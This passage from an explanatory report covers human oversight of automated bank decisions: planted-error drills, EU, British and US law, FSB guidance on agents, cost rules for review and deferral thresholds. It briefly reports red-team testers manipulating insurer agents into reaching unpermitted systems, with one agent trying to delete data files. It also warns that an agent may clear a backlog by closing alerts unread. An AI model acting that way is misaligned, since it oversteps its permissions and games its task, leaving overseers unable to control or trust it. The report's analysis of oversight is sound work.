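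Reviewers should have to show that they can catch errors, because a course certificate doesn't guarantee it. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. A bank could instead give each reviewer 20 planted errors a quarter and require them to catch at least 14. By chance, a reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would fail about 9% of the time, and one who catches only half would pass about 6% of the time. The bank also needs to limit false flags, or a reviewer could pass by flagging everything. Anyone who fails should work alongside a colleague until they pass a new test. If people lost their jobs for failing, they would have a strong reason to share the answers.

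The record of catch rates should cover the whole team as well as each person, broken down by type of error and version of the system. With 20 reviewers, the record would include 400 planted errors a quarter. A fall in the team's catch rate from 70% to 60% would be very unlikely to be due to chance, provided the errors were equally hard to spot. A six-point fall, like the one in Poland, could still be due to chance, so the bank would need another quarter's results to be reasonably sure.

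The hand-decided cases and drills would take about 6% of the reviewers' time, or slightly more than one full-time job across the team, plus the senior investigator's hours. That is much less work than rebuilding the skill after a failure, but it will look like waste in a year when nothing goes wrong. The accounting firm encouraged its staff to attend training and made it compulsory only after the errors came to light. To keep a bank's team from treating the drills as optional, internal audit could tell the board whenever the team skips one or lowers the pass mark.

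## What the law and the supervisors require

A bank's board can relax its own drills and tests, but the law requires some human involvement even if software does better in those tests. This requirement applies at fewer points than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Legislators have mostly let software make the decision and given the customer a right to an explanation or to human intervention afterwards.

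Much of what people call regulation in this field is guidance, which describes what a supervisor hopes to find when it examines a bank. Courts can enforce laws, and a bank that breaks one may have to pay a fine or compensation. Ignoring guidance is not an offence, but a supervisor that finds a badly controlled system can still act, because banks have a general duty to run themselves soundly. International bodies such as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) can only make recommendations.

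### Automated decisions about customers in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

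A bank may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the customer has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer put their side of the case, contest the result and have a person at the bank intervene. Software may therefore refuse a loan on its own, as long as somebody at the bank will review the refusal if the applicant asks.

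In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "refuse" each time. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates scores but doesn't lend. SCHUFA argued that any decision was the lender's. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

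The ruling sets no percentage for "strongly". A bank can get some idea of how strongly its underwriters rely on the score from its audit trail. If they approved only 4 of the last 2,000 applicants whose scores fell below the cut-off, the score is in effect making the decision. The case concerned an outside agency, but the same reasoning probably applies to a bank's own scorecard.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned the right to an explanation (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Sending her the formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different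 data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the customer's.

This favours explanations based on altered files, like those in Torres and colleagues' test. A language model's own account of its reasons might not satisfy the ruling, because it may describe principles the model never applied.

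From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further than Article 22. It entitles applicants to an explanation from the lender, a chance to give their view and a review of the decision whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. These rights apply even if the automated processing isn't the only basis for the decision, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 itself by clarifying that a bank may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

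A right to human review helps only the applicants who use it. Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly, and 2% of those refused ask for a review. If the wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the others, only about 6 of the 300 will get one. The right also doesn't catch loans that the bank should not have approved, because those borrowers won't ask for a review.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

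The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. Any system that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score counts as high-risk. This category doesn't cover loans to companies. The Act also makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so software that blocks card payments is not high-risk under this heading. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include banks' money-laundering monitoring.

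The Act will therefore place stricter requirements on a bank's small-loan scorecard than on the system that closes its alerts, although mistakes on alerts stay hidden for longer. The Act is meant to protect people's safety and rights, and legislators evidently saw refused loans as the main way a bank could threaten them. Customers whose accounts are wrongly frozen might consider that a greater threat.

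Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they behave abnormally, interpret their output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The experiments on reviewers give little reason to think that awareness is enough to prevent it.

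Article 26 requires a bank that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must monitor the system, suspend its use if it may endanger people's health, safety or rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a bank must assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights, and the assessment must cover how the bank will organise human oversight (Article 27). A bank that builds its own scorecard has the developer's duties as well as the user's.

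Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A person on the loop could satisfy both, if she has the training and authority to intervene and the system gives her enough information to know when she should. The last condition is the hardest, because a bank can document a supervisor's training and authority much more easily than her ability to notice a fault.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. National Law Review includes credit assessment among the postponed uses, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring. Systems already in service on the new date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could run an old scorecard for years without meeting these duties, though Article 22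 of the GDPR already applies to the scorecard.

### Banking rules that require a person

Some of the strictest requirements for human involvement are in banking and trading law, which gets less attention in debates about AI.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. It allows banks to use automated decisions, including those of AI systems, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when a bank accepts or refuses a customer, decides whether to keep them, or changes how closely it checks them. Closing an alert is not among these decisions, so a system may close the café owner's alert on its own, but a person must be involved in any decision to close his account.

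For corporate loans, the relevant law is the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013. Some banks use their own statistical models to rate borrowers and calculate how much capital the bank needs. Article 174 requires these banks to complement the models with human judgement and oversight, to find and limit errors caused by the models' weaknesses. Reviewers must also consider relevant information that the model leaves out, which could include soft information. The rule applies to the borrower's rating and leaves the lending decision to the bank.

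EU rules on algorithmic trading contain the clearest case of a human in the loop. Firms must have automatic controls that block orders above set limits. If a firm wants to send a blocked order, its risk management function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may do this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The rule applies to orders sent by algorithms, not to the limits a bank sets for a client. Credit Suisse tolerated Archegos's breaches for months, which a similar rule for client limits would have made much harder.

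Under trading law, machines therefore do the routine blocking of orders, and a person decides on exceptions. This makes sense when a bad order can do damage within seconds, as at Knight Capital, and delaying an order usually does little harm.

### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, whose main provisions took effect in February 2026. A bank may now let software make significant decisions without having to meet one of three exceptions, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must tell customers about such decisions and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result.

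Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. An underwriter who follows a score nearly every time would therefore have difficulty showing meaningful involvement in Britain too. The government can add detail by regulation.

Money-laundering law requires a person to judge suspicious cases. Bank staff who suspect money laundering must report it to the bank's nominated officer, who must decide whether the report gives grounds for suspicion. If it does, the officer must normally tell the National Crime Agency, and failing to do so can be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Software can advise the officer but can't take over this duty. However, the duty begins only when a case reaches the officer. If a system wrongly closes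 an alert before any employee sees it, staff may never form a suspicion to report.

The PRA's model risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. They cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and controls that limit the damage from a poor model. They are expectations, not rules, but a bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of the principles to complex rule-based software that materially affects their decisions, which might cover systems like those that failed at Metro and Starling.

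Personal liability gives these expectations much of their force. Under the senior managers regime, the PRA or the FCA can penalise a senior manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. He had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready for TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. The case didn't involve AI, but a manager who accepts an AI supplier's assurances without checking them could be penalised for the same reason. Most firms in the 2026 British survey relied on such assurances for their most important outside systems.

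Parliament's Treasury Committee thought all this was too vague. In January 2026 it said that the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that risked serious harm to consumers and the financial system. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need before they count as having taken reasonable steps. It also wanted stress tests based on AI failures.

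The Bank of England replied that it had already taken steps to assess the risks. The FCA welcomed the attention, but it has long preferred existing rules to AI-specific ones, arguing that the technology changes too fast. That is a good reason not to write detailed rules about a particular kind of model, but a weaker reason not to tell senior managers what "reasonable steps" means when an agent closes alerts, because that question will still arise when the model changes.

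### The United States

No federal law gives Americans a general right to have a person review an automated loan decision, but applicants do have a right to the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer must usually notify them within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell them how to get them. Saying that the applicant missed the required score is not enough. The lender has to give larger companies written reasons only if they ask.

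The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The loan officer who wrote "weak outlook for the sector" in his file would break this rule if he gave the applicant the same reason. A lender that sends applicants whatever explanation a language model produces may also be breaking it.

The American agencies have recently eased their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, took effect in April. It replaced a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and SR 11-7, the 2011 text on which many banks had based their procedures. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

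SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The guidance keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made, which Bank of America's testers evidently lacked.

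The guidance has two large gaps. It does not cover generative AI or agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that uses a conventional machine-learning model to close alerts must therefore look beyond the guidance if it switches to a language model that does the same job less predictably, because the agencies still expect it to work out suitable controls for itself. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it probably would not have covered Starling's sanctions filter or Knight's order router.

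Even where the guidance applies, it may be hard to follow. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened, which a bank can seldom do for closed alerts. It also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations and controls its use.

The agencies acknowledged the gap for newer systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, says a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, will come "in the near future". That request would only collect views, so any guidance would come later. In the meantime, the OCC's November framework for examiners covers these systems at national banks, but it doesn't require a person to approve any particular decision.

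### International guidance on agents

The FSB published its final recommendations on 15 October 2026, after consulting on a draft in June. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists its 12 practices, one of which is human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy. The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and their uses of AI.

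The final version is stricter about AI agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, it says that more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval.

Besides the threshold on transaction value, the FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. It also suggests giving agents no access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment.

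A bank needs to choose its triggers carefully. An agent that needs approval only for refunds above £1,000 could pay one fraudster fifty refunds of £990, a total of £49,500, without anyone seeing them. A second trigger based on the daily total per customer would stop this after the first few. Agents can also exceed their authority without making any payment. DIGIT describes one of the FSB's cases, in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A trigger that the agent has to activate would be little use there, so the bank has to enforce the limit in the software around the agent by refusing it access.

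The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that, as agents spread, banks should adapt their human resources processes to treat them as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

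The comparison with employees was partly useful, since an agent does need an identity, limited permissions and somebody responsible for it. But a month of good work is a weaker guide to an agent's future behaviour than to an analyst's, because a supplier's update may change how the agent behaves. An analyst told to clear a backlog of alerts also knows that closing them all unread would not count, and an agent may not. The draft in any case stated that institutions and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

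The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, took a similar approach in the guidelines on AI risk it proposed in November 2025. Under these, banks would keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and match controls, including human oversight, to the rating. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it considers a bank's compliance with them when assessing the bank's risk.

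In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is responsible for digital policy, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in all industries. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before launch, then setting checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly one that is hard to undo. Whether an action can be undone is often a better test for requiring approval than the amount of money involved, because a bank can recover a large transfer between two of its own accounts in minutes but may never recover a small payment to a fraudster.

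### The five decisions compared

The table covers binding law only. Where the date is in the future, the duty has been enacted but doesn't apply yet.

| Decision | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | No approval by a person; review on request if the effect on the customer is significant | Same | No person required |
| Small consumer loan | Review by a person on request; trained overseers for the scoring system from December 2027 | Review by a person on request | Specific reasons for a refusal; no general right to a person |
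| Money-laundering alert | No person required to close it; from July 2027, a person involved in refusing or dropping a customer | Nominated officer decides on suspicions that staff report | A named compliance officer runs the programme; no person required to close an alert |
| Corporate loan | Human judgement alongside the rating model, if the bank uses its own models to set capital | Same | Reasons for a refusal, for larger firms on request |
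| Breach of a trading limit | Automatic blocks on algorithmic orders; a designated person authorises any exception | Broadly the same | Automatic blocks on brokers' orders; the chief executive certifies the controls every year |

It is often unclear whether a blocked card payment affects the customer significantly. Having to use another card in a supermarket probably doesn't, but being unable to pay for anything for a week might.

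The gap is most striking for money-laundering alerts. There is little evidence on whether people or AI decide them better, and none of the three legal systems requires a person to close them. Customer complaints can't be relied on to expose wrong decisions either, because a bank generally may not tell customers that it has reported them, and a launderer has no reason to complain when the system wrongly closes an alert. Supervisors do penalise banks whose monitoring fails, as they did Bank of America, but usually years later.

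### When a person's involvement is meaningful

How European and British law apply depends on whether a person's involvement is real. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber in 2023. Uber had shut drivers out of its app after its software flagged them for possible fraud, and said employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown that they had any real influence on the decision. A bank in the same position would need to show what its reviewers looked at and what they were free to change.

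The FSB's draft defines meaningful oversight as people having "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is a useful addition because ability and authority weren't enough at Credit Suisse, whose managers could have stopped Archegos but were afraid of losing the client. The draft suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and having systems monitored by people who didn't help build them.

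It also recommends looking into reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations. How much such a record proves depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the system is wrong on 0.5% of cases and a careful reviewer catches 60% of its errors. She should then correct about 6 decisions in 2,000, and has only about a 0.25% chance of correcting none, so a reviewer who corrects none is almost certainly not reviewing properly. But if the system is wrong on only 0.05% of cases, a careful reviewer has a 55% chance of correcting none in 2,000. As the system improves, a record of approvals proves less, and the bank has more need of planted errors to show a court or a supervisor that the reviewer was checking the cases.

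## How to choose which decisions a person should make

Where the law doesn't require a person, a bank has to decide which decisions people should review. Reviewing all of them would use up much of the saving from automation, but without any review, nobody would catch the system's mistakes. The right amount depends on what each review costs and how much loss it is likely to prevent.

### What makes a decision worth reviewing

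The size of the loss that the bank couldn't undo matters most. A bank can refund a fee it charged by mistake, but it can't give back a house it has repossessed and sold. The loss should also include harm to customers, even when the bank loses almost nothing. If a bank wrongly freezes a café owner's account, it loses a few pounds in fees, but he may be unable to pay his staff.

The number of similar past cases determines how well the bank knows the system's error rate. If developers have twelve such cases and the system got all of them right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%. Errors also accumulate until the bank learns the outcomes of the system's decisions. If that takes 18 months, a system that makes five wrong decisions a day will have made about 2,700 by the time the bank sees the first results.

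The bank should also ask whether the reviewer knows anything that the system doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model of people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence, and so count twice the facts that they and the AI share. If the overlap in information is large, the AI does better alone whenever it is more accurate than the person. If the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be more accurate by some margin before the bank should drop the person. Somebody who allowed for the overlap perfectly would always add something, but few people can do that.

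Many proposals leave out this last question, whether a person would improve the decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the type of oversight to the level of risk, with a human in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones. That would put a person in the loop for a risky decision even if she had nothing to add. Pan's article in The Business Times lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as criteria, although he also wants banks to check whether reviews change outcomes.

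### When review pays

A bank can combine most of these considerations in one rule. Reviewing a case pays if

p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·M > k

Here p is the chance that the system is wrong, c is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and L is the loss they avoid by catching one. Reviewers also wrongly override a share f of the system's correct decisions, which costs M each time. Reviewing one case costs k.

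The figures in the following examples are invented. Suppose a system approves small consumer loans and is wrong about 2% of them. Underwriters who review the loans catch 60% of these errors, saving £4,000 per error, but they also refuse 2% of the good borrowers, losing £500 in profit on each. The average gain from reviewing a loan is 0.02 × 0.6 × £4,000 − 0.98 × 0.02 × £500, or about £38. A review costs £15, so reviewing these loans is worthwhile.

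The result depends on how good the reviewers are. If they refused 6% of good borrowers instead of 2%, the gain would fall to about £19. If they refused more than 6.7%, the bank would do better without them.

Now suppose the system blocks card payments, 5% of its blocks are wrong, and each wrong block costs £20 in lost fees and goodwill. Even if reviewers never overrode a correct block, a £3 review would gain only 0.05 × 0.6 × £20 = £0.60. The bank would do better to text the customer to ask whether the payment is theirs, because a text costs pennies and the customer knows the answer.

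Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested a similar rule on predictions of when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They showed that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the reviewer receives. Their model was right on 93% of those cases, so simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time made the results worse, while those who were right 95% of the time improved them. A bank should therefore compare its reviewers' accuracy with the system's on the difficult cases sent for review, where both will probably do worse than usual.

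### The other three decisions

The table applies the rule to all five decisions, again with invented figures. For the alert, L is the harm from wrongly closing it and M is the cost of a needless investigation.

| Decision | p | c | L | f | M | Gain per case | k | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small consumer loan | 2% | 60% | £4,000 | 2% | £500 | £38 | £15 | Yes |
| Card block | 5% | 60% | £20 | 0% | – | £0.60 | £3 | No |
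| Closed money-laundering alert | 0.5% | 60% | Unknown | 2% | £60 | Unknown | £8 | Only if L is above about £3,100 |
| Corporate loan of £10 million | 1% | 30% | £4 million | 5% | £100,000 | £7,050 | £3,000 | Yes |
| Breach of a trading limit | 5% | 50% | £200,000 | 10% | £10,000 | £4,050 | £200 | Yes |

Whether a person should review an alert depends on whose losses the bank counts. Bank of America's penalty came to at most 24 cents for each dollar of suspicious transactions it reported late. At that rate, wrongly closing the alert on the café owner's £9,400 would cost a bank about £2,300, which is less than the £3,100 needed to justify a review. But a penalty reflects only the bank's loss. If the deposits came from selling drugs or defrauding pensioners, the harm to other people could easily exceed £3,100.

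Whether the officer should review the corporate loan depends on what she knows. The table assumes that she has visited the company and catches 30% of the system's errors. If she reads only the same file as the system, she might catch 15%. The gain from reviewing the same loan then falls to £1,050, which is less than the £3,000 cost of her time.

Based on these figures, reviewing breaches of trading limits is easily worthwhile. But the figures describe ordinary breaches, and the greatest danger to a bank comes from very unusual ones.

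### Where the rule breaks down

Suppose one breach in 10,000 ends in a loss of £4 billion. That possibility adds £400,000 to the expected loss from each breach, 40 times the ordinary losses in the table. A bank with 150 breaches a year would have an 86% chance of seeing no such case in ten years, so an average from its records would very likely be far too low. The rule also treats one loss of £4 billion as equivalent to 20,000 losses of £200,000. A bank might absorb the smaller losses over many years but fail after the large one.

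For such decisions, the bank should estimate the most it could lose and set an amount above which a person must decide, regardless of what the rule suggests. That person should not earn anything from the trade, or the bank may tolerate breaches, as Credit Suisse did.

The rule also assumes that errors are unrelated. Suppose a faulty data feed doubles the income shown for 200 loan applicants, and the system approves them all. Reviewers who normally catch 60% of errors should catch 120 of these, but they see the same false income and may catch none. But if one underwriter phones one employer and discovers the fault, the bank can correct all 200. Her call is then worth far more than the £4,000 saved on that loan. The rule leaves this out because it treats each case separately.

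Some harms of automation, such as the gradual loss of people who could take over, don't come from any single case. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes scoring each role for these harms before automating it. The researchers, who work at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, would keep the person if replacing them would destroy too much unwritten knowledge or leave the bank without a manual fallback. They would also look at the whole process, because automating several tasks may leave nobody able to run it by hand, even if each task is safe to automate on its own. Their method raises a warning when automated tasks make up at least 80% of the working time.

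The scores combine expert opinions and are not Santander's policy, so a decision shouldn't depend on the difference between a score of 0.69 and the limit of 0.70. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also cancel the warning if a regulator requires a person at any step. This is hard to justify, because the person who signs off one step may not know how to do the others.

### What oversight costs

Pan's figure of 70% to 75% for the cost of oversight comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, written in mid-2026. Use of the AI model often accounts for only 20% to 25% of variable running costs. McKinsey presents these figures as typical for customer service in banking, but does not explain its method or name a bank. The figures exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight must be a smaller share of the total.

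McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when it signs up new bank customers. If oversight accounted for 70% of an agent's variable costs with 15% of its runs under review, reviewing every run would raise those costs about fivefold. But in McKinsey's illustration of opening an account, the cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents.

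To decide whether a person should review a case, the bank needs to compare the cost of that review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Spending a high share of the system's budget on oversight doesn't prove that the bank reviews too much. If the price of using the model halved, that share would rise even though the reviewers did the same work.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more of an agent's actions can make the outcome less safe, because reviewers tire. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 500 loan decisions, and 5 of those errors are among the 50 decisions it rates as most doubtful. A reviewer who reads only those 50 and catches 60% of the errors in them will find 3. If she reads all 500 and her catch rate drops to 20%, she will find 2.

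### Referring the uncertain cases

The system can help choose the 50 loans if it gives a probability with each decision. Under Chow's rule, it decides alone only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957.

If reviewers never made mistakes, a review would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an error times its cost, L, was greater than the cost of the review, k. The system should then refer any case in which its confidence is below 1 − k/L, a formula that *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives for language models. For the consumer loan, this threshold is 1 − 15/4,000, or 99.6%.

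Real reviewers miss errors and introduce new ones, so fewer cases are worth referring. Solving the review rule for p gives

p > (k + f·M) / (c·L + f·M)

With the same loan figures, the system should refer a loan to a person when the chance of error is above about 1.04%, which means a confidence below about 99%. For the card block, the same calculation gives a threshold of 25%, so the bank could leave most blocks alone and review only those in which the system was less than 75% confident.

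The threshold should also depend on what the system decided. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day was 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm 3 times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, the system should then refer a "safe" verdict if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "too warm" verdict only if that chance is above 33%. A bank could likewise set a much lower threshold for reviewing decisions to close an alert than decisions to escalate one. If it has too few reviewers, it should start with the cases where a review saves the most. For example, a £50,000 loan with a 1% chance of error should come before a £1,000 loan with a 10% chance.

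Chow's rule takes no account of who will review the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that has low confidence on an unusual kind of skin cancer, and a doctor who is even worse at recognising it. The model should then make the decision anyway. In their alternative, "learning to defer", developers also train the system on the reviewer's record, so that it refers the cases in which the reviewer is likely to do better. If the reviewer were equally good at everything, this would give the same result as Chow's rule. Learning to defer can also make decisions fairer. If underwriters are prejudiced against a district, a less biased system should send them fewer applications from it.

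Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, jointly train the part of a system that decides cases and the part that refers cases to an expert. They show that training the two separately can fail because a simple model that tries to fit every case may do badly on all of them, whereas one that leaves some cases to the expert can concentrate on the rest. For example, if a bank's officers are excellent at judging family firms, a model trained to work with them could leave those firms to the officers and become better at judging property companies.

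This training requires both the reviewer's verdict and the truth for the same cases, and banks seldom know the truth about alerts. Researchers have instead relied heavily on simulated reviewers. Alves (2023), in *FiFAR*, built an artificial set of bank fraud cases with 50 simulated analysts, each with a limited workload, because no public data existed. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also uses simulated verdicts in its fraud experiments. Tests with simulated analysts can show that a method works as designed, but they don't capture how boredom or concern about bonuses affects real analysts.

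### When the system is confidently wrong

If a system refers only low-confidence cases to a person, that person won't see the wrong answers it gives with high confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguous cases, where similar past cases went both ways, from novel ones unlike anything in the training data. Low confidence is a good sign of ambiguity, but a model can give a novel case a high confidence score. A gang that launders money through a café is even harder to detect, because its deposits look like those of an ordinary café.

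In Yu and colleagues' tests, Chow's rule had the lowest loss on the river used to train the model, at 0.416 review units a day compared with 0.567 for a more elaborate estimate of the model's errors. When the researchers moved the model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days, yet Chow's rule referred only 8% to 36% of days to people. A separate check of whether the data resembled the training data flagged every day at every station. Sending every day's decision to people gave the lowest loss at eight of the ten stations, but only because the simulated reviewers never made mistakes and had unlimited time.

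A bank that takes its scorecard into a new country is in much the same position, and should expect people to review every application until it has local results. The data check also can't detect when the meaning of the data changes, as the meaning of "no missed payments" did during the pandemic.

Language models add a further difficulty because their confidence often doesn't match their accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, including whether the online lender Lending Club had approved a loan, and then either act or escalate. The researchers used the escalations to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

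The models also differed widely in how much risk they accepted. Some tended to act when they were only a little more than 50% likely to be right, and others escalated most cases even at 90%. Neither the maker nor the size of a model predicted which it would do. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 65% of the time, which rose to 87% when it was told the penalty for an error and allowed to reason for longer.

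Training one model to do the cost calculation step by step raised its score to 100% when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. When they didn't, the model generated its own figure and its score fell to about 84%. So the model could learn to apply the rule but couldn't produce a reliable accuracy figure. The models in the study are no longer the newest, and a bank would have to test the version it uses. Medical AI has a similar problem. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits in which models' average stated confidence in their wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

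Conventional credit models also need correction. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained one on Lending Club's loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. Its predicted default rates differed from the actual rates by an average of 29 percentage points. Rescaling the predictions using known outcomes cut the average gap to 6 points, but that may still be too large for a threshold that separates a 0.5% chance of error from a 1.5% chance.

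### What a clean sample proves

Since the system's confidence can't reveal every error, people also have to check a random sample of the cases it decides alone. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A bank that finds none can therefore be fairly sure that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is much lower. At 1%, the system would make 1,000 wrong decisions in 100,000 alerts a year.

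As a rule of thumb, if checkers find no errors in a sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of cases checked. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 cases with no errors, or 500 hours of checking at ten minutes each. This assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the true error rate could be almost 1.7% even when they find no errors in 300 cases.

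A random sample is also likely to miss a small cluster of errors. If a fault affects 100 of the 100,000 alerts, all from one branch, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one of them. The bank can improve its chances by sampling separately from each branch, product and type of customer, and by taking extra cases wherever something has recently changed.

### From shadow mode to limited autonomy

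A bank can give a system more freedom in stages as evidence builds up. The conditions below are one possible set. The bank should write its own before the system starts, because managers who already depend on the savings will be tempted to relax the conditions, as Credit Suisse did with its limits.

| Stage | What the system does | Condition for moving on | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
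| Shadow mode | Gives verdicts that have no effect | Senior staff who don't know the source of each verdict rate the system at least as highly as analysts | – |
| Advice | Recommends; a person decides every case | Its advice stays accurate for six months, and reviewers catch enough planted errors | Accuracy falls, or the supplier changes the model |
| Limited autonomy | Decides cases in which review doesn't pay, up to a fixed value | A year of random samples stays within the error limit | Errors in a sample reach a set number, or the mix of cases changes sharply |
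| Wider autonomy | Decides most cases; people check samples and set limits | – | Any of the above, or too few people remain who could take over |

When a bank chooses how many errors will send a system back, it has to weigh false alarms against slow detection. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 0.5% and checks 300 cases a month, and so expects one or two errors. If it sends the system back whenever a sample contains five or more, it will do so needlessly about once every four and a half years. If the true rate rises to 2%, it has a 71% chance of reacting in the first month. With a threshold of two errors, the bank would react sooner but would also send the system back needlessly in almost half of all normal months.

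Moving back need not affect every case. If the errors all concern new business customers, the system can return to giving advice on those cases and keep deciding the others. A new version of the model should spend some time in shadow mode, even if the supplier describes the change as minor, because the old results may no longer apply.

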